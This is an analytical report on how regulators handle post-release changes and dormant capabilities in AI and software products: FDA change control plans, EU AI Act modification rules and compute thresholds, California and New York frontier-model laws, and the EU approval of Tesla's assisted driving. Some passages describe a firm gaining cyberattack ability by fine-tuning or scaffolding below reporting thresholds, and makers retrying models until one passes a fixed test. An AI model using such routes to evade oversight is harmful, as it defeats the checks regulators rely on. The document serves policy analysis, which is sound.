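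The complaint about narrowness is fair for a company that expects to change direction, but the FDA needs much of that narrowness to approve the change at all. A condition such as "improve the alarm" would give the maker more freedom, but nobody could later determine whether an update had met it. The FDA also accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. A maker that finds its plan useless loses only the effort of writing it, because it can still file an ordinary submission.

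Critics can also object that the maker both produces the evidence and judges it. Makers run the studies for ordinary submissions too, but the FDA sees those results before patients are exposed to the change. Under a plan, the maker keeps the same information on file. The main safeguard is that the criteria are fixed in advance, so the maker cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. The maker also risks legal action if an inspector finds that it did not follow the plan.

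Fixed criteria are less protective if the maker can keep trying. Suppose it trains 20 candidate models, each of which loses the full 3 points of sensitivity. With a 95% interval, each has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. Reusing one set of test cases adds to the problem, because the developers gradually learn what scores well on it. In an appendix of questions for makers, the FDA asks how they will prevent this. The guidance sets no limit on the number of attempts, though a reviewer could reasonably insist on one.

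The objection about drift is the most mathematically developed. Each update may make a device only slightly worse, but a long series of them can add up to a bad device. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* calls this "bio-creep" and compares simple approval policies, which may not guarantee any limit on the rate of wrong approvals, with policies that control that rate. The FDA's 2019 proposal for change protocols included no specific design, according to the same paper.

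If each version only had to stay within 3 points of its predecessor, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 77% over five permitted updates. The FDA's intensive care example measures the margin from the original device, so sensitivity must stay at or above 89% however many updates follow, apart from statistical error. The general advice to test against both the original and the latest version also guards against gradual decline. Congress limited drift between products too, by requiring another company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version before any planned changes. However, an updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

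These replies cover only what the maker measures. Overall sensitivity could hold steady while sensitivity falls for a group of patients too rare to show up in the test, which is why the FDA asks about subgroups and about monitoring after release. The patients may also change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval when the data shift over time, possibly because of the algorithm itself. It points out that some statistical methods control error only relative to the best available sequence of updates, and that even this sequence could be arbitrarily poor. An approval process can therefore choose sensibly among the available updates and still leave patients with a bad device.

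### Generative AI devices

A plan needs a list of changes and a test for each, which are harder to write for generative AI. A conventional device might return a probability that a lesion is malignant. By contrast, a generative system can take open-ended requests, perform many tasks and give different answers to similar questions, as HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Its maker can hardly list the possible outputs of the first version, let alone predict how an update will change them.

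The FDA has no settled answer yet. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, asking for feedback on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency had not previously set out a comprehensive regulatory vision for AI-enabled devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It also does not address whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal authority, according to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA is seeking feedback without a record of approvals to learn from.

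The discussion paper outlines a way to rank risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to check would rank low on both, and one that orders drugs by itself would rank high. To evaluate devices before sale, the FDA is considering a competency assessment that would combine benchmark tests outside the clinic with confirmation in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Monitoring after sale would be proportionate to the risk.

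A competency test samples what a system can do, much as a medical examination samples a student's knowledge, so the maker doesn't have to list the outputs. It also makes a change control plan less useful. In the intensive care example, a large enough test set covers the one thing the device does, but a benchmark for an open-ended system covers only the requests its designers thought of. An update could pass the whole benchmark and still change the answers to other requests. Makers could still write useful plans for generative devices with narrow jobs, such as drafting one type of radiology report, because the intended use would limit the requests.

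Many of these devices will contain a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and continues to update. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), some of the discussion paper's 26 questions concern "device master files" for such models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their own applications. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show independently that its device was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. If 30 companies' devices relied on one model, each company would have to check whether its device still performed as authorised when the developer released a new version. A plan could set the tests in advance, provided the developer kept the old version running until every company had finished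 testing.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, with competing advice on how to proceed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes but asked the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device.

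## What AI laws say about abilities that appear after release

A medical device maker with a predetermined change control plan has agreed its future changes with the FDA. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also lets a company plan changes in advance, but usually nobody outside the company has to agree to the plan. The Act treats AI systems, which are products such as recruitment tools, separately from the general-purpose AI models inside them, such as language models. California and New York have narrower laws that cover only the largest models and their developers. None of these laws requires a government to approve a frontier model before release. They deal with dormant capabilities mainly by defining which later changes require a new assessment or report.

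### High-risk systems and planned changes

Many of the Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to cars, so Regulation 156 still governs their updates.

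Before release, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most Annex III purposes, the provider does the check itself. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may need a notified body, an outside testing organisation authorised by a government.

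Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system is legally new and needs a new conformity assessment, although the provider need not repeat tests on parts the change did not affect.

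Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set out the changes to the system and its performance in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plans work on the same principle, but its reviewers can reject a plan whose tests are too weak. A company that assesses its own recruitment software writes its own plan for changes, decides whether the plan is good enough and later judges whether an update stayed within it. An authority may see the documents only if it investigates.

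Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but avoids reassessments later. In one of his examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the software to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system, because it made the changes, and would have to do the new assessment.

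Schnurr leaves several milder versions open:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

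The settings page is the closest of these to a function that is switched off at release. Changing a setting alters no code or training data, but it can change who gets interviews. Whether this counts as a planned change should depend on whether the vendor tested the range of settings it offers. If it assessed shortlists of 5 to 50 candidates, a move from 10 to 20 is a planned change. The same reasoning would apply to finished video analysis that the vendor ships switched off. Turning it on is a planned change if the vendor assessed the system with the analysis running, and probably a substantial modification otherwise.

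Changing one system can also make another work less well. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them on the ward afterwards, with alarm thresholds based partly on the first system's risk scores. The first vendor retrains its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and accuracy improves for elderly people. But a given score no longer indicates quite the same risk as when the second vendor tested its alarms, so the alarms may get worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The FDA's impact assessment would catch a harmful interaction between two changes to one device, but here the affected product belongs to another company.

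Gradual releases make it hard to say when a capability was activated. Schnurr notes that providers often route a random share of users to a new version or give selected customers a private preview. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its rules for such tests of high-risk systems require a written plan, official oversight and participants' consent. It has no equivalent rules for general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether a preview for 200 companies still counts as a test.

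In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal with the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

### Later dates and older systems

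None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus left Articles 3(23) and 43(4) unchanged.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

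This exemption could cover dormant functions that are switched on later. Suppose a vendor starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 with video analysis installed but switched off, and activates it a year later. The vendor could argue that the design has not changed because it already included the function. A regulator could reply that a system that begins judging faces and voices has changed significantly by any ordinary standard. I think the regulator's reading is probably better, but the text does not settle the question. Regulation 156 avoids this problem because it expressly covers functions that a maker enables later.

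### A ban that depends on what a system could do

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards can include filtering, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse.

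The provider of an image generator sold for furniture catalogues therefore has to consider what else the system can draw. Elsewhere in the Act, much depends on the provider's intended purpose, but under this rule a system's capabilities can be enough to make it illegal, even if the provider never advertised them and no customer has used them. Legislators could write such a rule because they could name the harmful output and a tester can recognise it. Because of the condition about technical modification, the rule probably doesn't cover an ability that appears only after somebody retrains the model.

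### General-purpose models

A model that can do many things has no single intended purpose, so the Act uses other tests. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate one as posing this risk (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The provider of a model with systemic risk does not need permission to release it, but must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

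According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer later does to its model is part of the same model's lifecycle. Even repeated fine-tuning does not legally create a new model, and the developer's duties continue throughout. An outside company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but its duties then cover only the modification.

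Lawyers and officials describe the one-third figure differently. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the amount of computing used is only an indication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one-third. On the law firm's reading, a modification that uses little computing but adds a dangerous ability could make somebody a provider, though a small company that reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude that such a modification could not.

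The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of systemic-risk models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, so developers can use it to discuss abilities the model does not have yet.

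Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation per answer, new uses, serious incidents, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete the new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

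This covers dormant capabilities better than the high-risk rules do, because it includes tools and computing per answer as well as training. But the developer decides what is material. If it concludes that a new browsing tool does not materially change the risk, the AI Office might not learn this until the next regular update.

### A dangerous ability below every threshold

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a 300-billion-parameter model. Training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The model completes 5% of a set of tasks that involve breaking into industrial control systems. A small firm then downloads it and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of specialist material. The fine-tuned model completes 60% of the same tasks.

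A common approximation for training a model of this type is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One-third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 150,000 times what the firm used. If the developer had kept its training compute secret, the firm could have used the fallback for systemic-risk models, which is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That is still about 37,000 times what the firm used. None of the methods in Epoch AI's survey of improvements made after training would have reached one-third either.

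If the firm instead leaves the weights unchanged and writes scaffolding that lets the model run attack tools, read the results and try again, it uses no training compute. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so an attempt of 50 million tokens needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A million attempts would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the fine-tuning threshold, but none of it would count because it isn't used for training.

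The firm would therefore normally have no obligations to the AI Office as a model provider, unless officials applied the broader "significant change" test. If the original developer had signed the Code, it might have to update its own report once it learned of the result, since a modification that took few resources had shown that it underestimated the risk. By then the modified weights could be on many computers.

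### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

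A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. A developer could set a strict or lax test, but readers could at least compare the frameworks.

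SB 53 also covers some abilities before they are released to the public. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

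Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to the Californian text. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires a published framework and a report for new or substantially modified frontier models, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing the state's approval.

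Neither state's law would have much effect on the small firm in the worked example. The original model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the model were larger, California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the developer itself used for training, and the firm used almost none. The laws are also hard to apply to new scaffolding, even from a large developer, because the developer could say that it had changed only the product around the model.

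### Criticisms of the triggers

Legal scholars and philosophers have criticised these triggers on several grounds. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the AI Act relies on judgements about whether an updated system is still the same one. He imagines software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its outputs, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless.

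Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its list of commitments about how it should work, and the degree to which it meets them. By that test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the provider planned the changes in advance. The proposal is useful because it makes the provider write down its commitments. Taken literally, however, it would count a system as new whether its accuracy rose or fell, so a regulator would need to allow a range.

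He also observes that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies that exist at the same time are the same system. This matters when customers run identical software with different functions switched on, because somebody has to decide whether test results from one copy are evidence about another.

AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with outside tools, raise a related difficulty. Schnurr asks what happens when a general-purpose agent drifts into a high-risk activity, such as screening job candidates, although nobody deployed it for that. There is no first assessment to compare with, and nobody deliberately changed the agent's purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is a strong conclusion, since no court has yet applied the rules to an agent, but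 it follows fairly naturally from a system of planned changes, because a provider that cannot find out what changed cannot show that the change stayed within its plan.

The computing threshold also gives companies an incentive to work around it. A company can often get a model to do something new either by fine-tuning it or by writing long instructions and giving it better tools. If fine-tuning might make the company a provider, it can use instructions and tools instead and get much of the same ability. Few companies need to do this at present, because most fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold.

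The high-risk rules are harder to avoid in this way. Schnurr lists revised instructions, added tools and altered filters, along with retraining, as changes that may affect compliance. In one of his examples, a company builds a recruiting tool from only a prompt template and access to someone else's chatbot. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chatbot's purpose, regardless of how much computing it used. This approach covers the purposes listed in Annex III, but a company would not declare help with a cyberattack as its product's purpose.

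Under the Omnibus, the original provider has to give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers can easily add such a statement to a contract, and customers may ignore it.

A threshold tied to the original training run also has the odd effect of letting outsiders use the most computing on the most capable models before they become providers. The limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵, and ten times higher for one trained with ten times as much. In the Commission's defence, a modifier can usually calculate its computing before it starts, whereas a test of capability is expensive and open to dispute. A much lower threshold would also burden thousands of companies whose fine-tuning is harmless, such as teaching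 a chatbot their returns policy.

Users may also not notice an update or understand what it changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes cases where an updated system answers the same question differently and even an expert user cannot explain why. A doctor who has learned over two years when to trust a diagnostic tool may be relying on habits that suited an earlier version. Many such updates are lawful and need no new assessment. Announcing all of them would make the important ones easy to miss, so the paper proposes thresholds above which the provider must tell users about a change, with different thresholds for different groups. This would help with changes the provider measures, but an ability it never tested for could appear without crossing any threshold.

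Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically. The FDA's comparison with the original device guards against gradual decline in a similar way. Otherwise he advises against reading "substantial modification" broadly, because he fears this would discourage companies from improving their products. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the paper's series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper states that its views are the author's own. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that faces a full reassessment for each bug fix may leave bugs in place.

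A "material model change" trigger would address several of these criticisms. It would depend on how much a change altered the model's abilities or risks, whatever mix of training, tools, permissions and computing produced it. The Code already does roughly this for companies that have signed it, so the main gain would come from making the rule binding and applying it to outside modifiers. Similarly, EU banks need their supervisor's permission for material changes to the internal models they use to calculate capital, but only have to notify the supervisor of smaller changes.

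A bank can calculate how much a new risk model changes its capital requirement, but an AI developer would have to run capability tests after every change that might be material, and those tests can miss things. A workable rule would probably need a list of changes that must always be reported, such as giving a model control of outside software or multiplying its computing budget by ten, so that a developer could not avoid reporting by testing badly. The rule would still be hard to enforce against small developers who modify models, because a regulator does not know who has downloaded them.

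### Approval, a report or nothing

AI laws rarely require outside approval for any kind of dormant ability. The EU will require it only for high-risk systems that a notified body must assess, mainly some biometric systems and AI in regulated products. In most other high-risk cases, the provider will do the new assessment itself. The table omits the ban on intimate images and child abuse material, which can apply to an ability as soon as it is foreseeable.

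| Kind of dormancy | EU high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | EU systemic-risk model whose developer signed the Code | California now, New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished function, switched off | New assessment if activation is a substantial modification; nothing new if the provider planned and assessed it | Updated report before activation if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Public report if the developer treats the result as a substantially modified model |
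| Equipment without a finished function | Nothing for the equipment alone; a new assessment may follow when the function arrives | Nothing separate, though the first report should describe foreseeable changes that would undermine it | Nothing until the developer releases a substantially modified model |
| Ability that nobody has discovered | Nothing while it is unknown; the provider must correct a system that turns out not to comply | Updated report once the developer has grounds to think its assessment was wrong | Nothing for the discovery alone; a report to the state if it leads to a critical safety incident |
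| Ability added by a later change | New assessment by whoever makes a substantial modification | Updated report by the developer for material changes; usually nothing from an outsider below one-third of the original computing | Public report for the developer's own substantial modifications; usually nothing from an outsider |

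## Functions switched on in products already sold

In autumn 2014 Tesla began building cars with a camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors that their software hardly used. An update about a year later added automatic steering on motorways. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It sold the function as a paid option before finishing the software, and warned buyers that delivery depended on more testing and on regulators.

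Many of those cars still lack the function in Europe. The Dutch approval of 10 April 2026 covers only Teslas with the latest hardware, which the company introduced in 2023. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, counted about 6,500 such cars in Finland in June and noted that Tesla had not started a corresponding procedure for older cars. The authorities that approved the 2016 cars had no finished driving function to assess, so their approval was no evidence that it would ever work, and buyers carried the risk that it would not.

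### An exemption with an expiry date

Tesla's system didn't fit the existing rules when it arrived. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. European law already allowed hands-off systems on motorways but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel elsewhere, which Tesla's system does not. Traficom lists two more departures from the rules. The car may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when the system is unsure of the limit, and the system operates as a single whole, whereas some requirements assume separate functions working side by side. Tesla considered the rules outdated and argued that complying would make its functions unsafe and in many cases unusable, according to heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU*.

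Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, provides for this situation. A maker can get approval for technology that conflicts with established requirements if it demonstrates at least equivalent safety and environmental protection. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A national authority assesses the technology and issues a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
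2. The authority asks the European Commission for permission to extend the approval to the whole EU. Other member states may recognise the provisional approval on their own roads in the meantime.
3. The Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where every member state has a seat, votes. A yes needs at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.
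4. If the committee rejects the request, the national approvals expire after six months. If it agrees, the Commission adapts the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. After that, any manufacturer can use it.

The RDW has completed the first two steps. It notes that Ford used the same route before Tesla, obtaining Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system supports the driver on far more kinds of road, so the RDW had more to test.

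### What the RDW tested

The assessment took more than 18 months. Besides its 3,000 hours of testing, RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs, which included dense city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, gives the distance as 1.6 million kilometres and the number of requirements as more than 400.

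Much of the safety case rests on the RDW's comparison of data from the most recent Teslas without the system and data from test cars that had it. Tesla had collected and analysed much of the data itself. The RDW checked whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

I think the control group was well chosen. A recent Tesla without the system already has automatic emergency braking and the other crash-avoidance equipment that EU law requires, so the comparison comes close to isolating what the new function adds. Comparing the test cars with the average car on Dutch roads would mostly have shown that new cars are safer than old ones.

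The drivers are a bigger problem. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland, according to Traficom. If they also drove most of the test cars elsewhere in Europe, the comparison was between professionals watching for mistakes and ordinary owners making everyday trips. The RDW may have corrected for this, but it has not published the analysis.

The distance is also short for judging serious crashes. Traffic in the safer European countries kills very roughly five people per billion kilometres, so the expected number of deaths over 1.8 million kilometres is about 0.009. The comparison presumably relied on more common events, such as hard braking or drifting out of a lane, and how well those predict deaths is a separate question.

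In April, the RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, it called the system at least as safe. The later wording is closer to the test in Article 39, which requires a new technology to match the existing standard, not improve on it.

### Activation in a car that has aged

Popa reports that Dutch owners have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. The cars did not need a new inspection. Finland requires a modification inspection for some changes to a registered car, but Traficom also decided that adding this function does not require one, because the approving authority has already assessed the car with the system in it under the international rules on software updates (UN Regulation 156).

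That reasoning holds if the owner's car still resembles the one the authority assessed. In June, Traficom was still undecided about cars whose owners had already made changes that require an inspection, such as fitting unusual tyres or lowering the suspension. It thought there were very few such cars. It also examined how the Dutch approval had allowed for wear, since Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular condition checks.

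When a carmaker adds automatic steering three years after the sale, the cars have worn tyres, repaired bumpers and perhaps a replacement windscreen in front of the camera. Such problems come up much less when a function is present from the start. A regulator can deal with them by testing aged cars or requiring the software to check its own sensors, but only if it anticipates them.

### What changed after the approval

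The original terms required Tesla to report safety-critical incidents and to submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek. The RDW has raised this to monthly for now. If the reports show a problem, the RDW can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

When the RDW published its figure of 24 million kilometres in June, it reported no relevant incidents. By late November it was saying that it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The later statement is weaker because it would still be true if there had been incidents that the RDW judged not to need action.

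Meanwhile, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had recognised the Dutch approval by September without tests of their own, Popa writes. Finland took longer because Traficom had questions. For example, it asked whether a driver whose hands are off the wheel can quickly take hold of it while the system is turning it, and how the car would overtake on winding two-way roads where hills block the view. It recognised the approval in November and allowed immediate use (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). By Jakobi's count, twelve member states had recognised the approval by early December.

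The most disputed feature was the speed offset, a setting with which the driver could allow the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the car could go up to 120 km/h, though it would still adapt to the situation rather than hold that speed as cruise control does. Tesla argued that the system sometimes misreads a limit and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility but observed that the setting also enables deliberate speeding.

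Germany made its support depend partly on this setting. In October its transport ministry announced that it had agreed with Tesla on a maximum offset of 10%, and that Tesla had offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). Tesla then asked the RDW for the change, which it approved on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The same car on the same road can now go up to 88 km/h. The offset returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default.

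Tesla sends the change over the air. According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the RDW concluded that the change would not harm how the system works or have unexpected effects. It also concluded that the existing approval still applied under the same conditions and so needed no amendment. The RDW informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval by then.

A setting that could decide an EU vote moved from 50% to 10% without a change to the approval document. That is reasonable for a restriction, since a car that speeds less needs no new proof of safety, but someone who read only the approval would not have known which limit applied. The episode shows that a regulator can get part of a function removed after thousands of people have started using it, at least when the maker controls the updates and wants something from the regulator.

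France will vote in favour if the vote goes ahead on 15 December, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). According to Jakobi, the Commission has written that all parties still consider technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release, and the Dutch submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier. The system the committee votes on will therefore differ in several ways from the one the RDW approved in April.

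### The critics' case and the RDW's reply

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group based in Brussels, has been the most persistent critic. Six days after the approval, it sent the RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for public evidence of the safety benefit, measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and an explanation of how the RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. It also cited American insurance research from 2024 that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

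Overreliance seems to me the most serious of these concerns because, according to a specialist at Traficom, active monitoring by the driver is the system's primary means of managing risk. A driver has less reason to watch a system that makes a mistake every few months than one that makes a mistake every hour. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of American Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted, some of whom had got around the cabin camera with sunglasses or a doll's head.

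Eighteen months of tests could miss how drivers behave once they get bored. Test drivers know that the authority is watching, and even a trial with ordinary drivers would have to last long enough for boredom to set in. ETSC therefore asked governments to wait for meaningful data from Dutch roads. Its June letter to ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), also mentioned footage of the system crossing solid lane lines in the Netherlands and two American investigations, one into cars running red lights and the other into missing warnings when camera visibility is poor.

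The RDW responds to American evidence by saying that European cars run different software, so the versions are not directly comparable. This is a fair reason not to use an American crash rate in a Dutch assessment, but a weaker reason to set aside American findings about drivers, who probably get used to a reliable system in much the same way in both places. European driver monitoring may be stricter, but ETSC says outsiders cannot check how well it works.

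They cannot check because the safety file is not public. According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. RDW cites commercial confidentiality and the legal limits on what it can disclose. It also denies relying on Tesla's word, pointing to its own test runs and equipment and its checks on Tesla's data. ETSC notes that Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. If that report is right, checks like RDW's mattered a great deal.

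Emails from before the approval show part of how the assessment went. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), which draws on correspondence obtained by Reuters, reports that Tesla called a €365,000 bill for five months' work extremely high and withheld payment until it received an hourly breakdown. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. When Tesla argued that its own reports should be enough without an inspector present, the RDW offered to monitor part of the tests remotely. Tesla also objected to a meeting about over-the-air updates, and an RDW employee answered that the authority did not "question the quality and process" of those updates.

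These emails don't show that the RDW's conclusion was wrong, and a regulator may have good reasons for remote monitoring. The last exchange is the most troubling for functions that arrive after sale, because under Regulation 156 the maker decides whether an update needs the authority's attention. An authority that prefers not to look closely at the update process gives up one of its few independent checks. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) described emails in which several regulators elsewhere questioned the system's stated safety benefits.

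ETSC has two further objections, one legal and one procedural. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argued in September that the speed offset broke both sets of rules. The cut to 10% reduced the practical problem but still lets the car exceed the speed limit. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the committee is in effect making policy on hands-off driving in cities, because a yes vote leads to new rules for every manufacturer, and that it does so behind closed doors with no formal role for outsiders.

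The evidence suggests that the RDW can rebut the charge that it merely trusted Tesla, but it has not yet responded adequately to the request for results. It could publish the outcomes it compared, the number of events on each side of the comparison and the margin of error without revealing how Tesla's software works. American medical regulators routinely publish such summaries.

### Apple's headphones and watches

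Apple's AirPods Pro 2 went on sale in September 2022 as ordinary wireless headphones. On 12 September 2024, the FDA authorised software that turns them into a hearing aid for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Apple delivered it as a free update the following month. The owner takes a hearing test on an iPhone, and the software sets the amplification to match the results.

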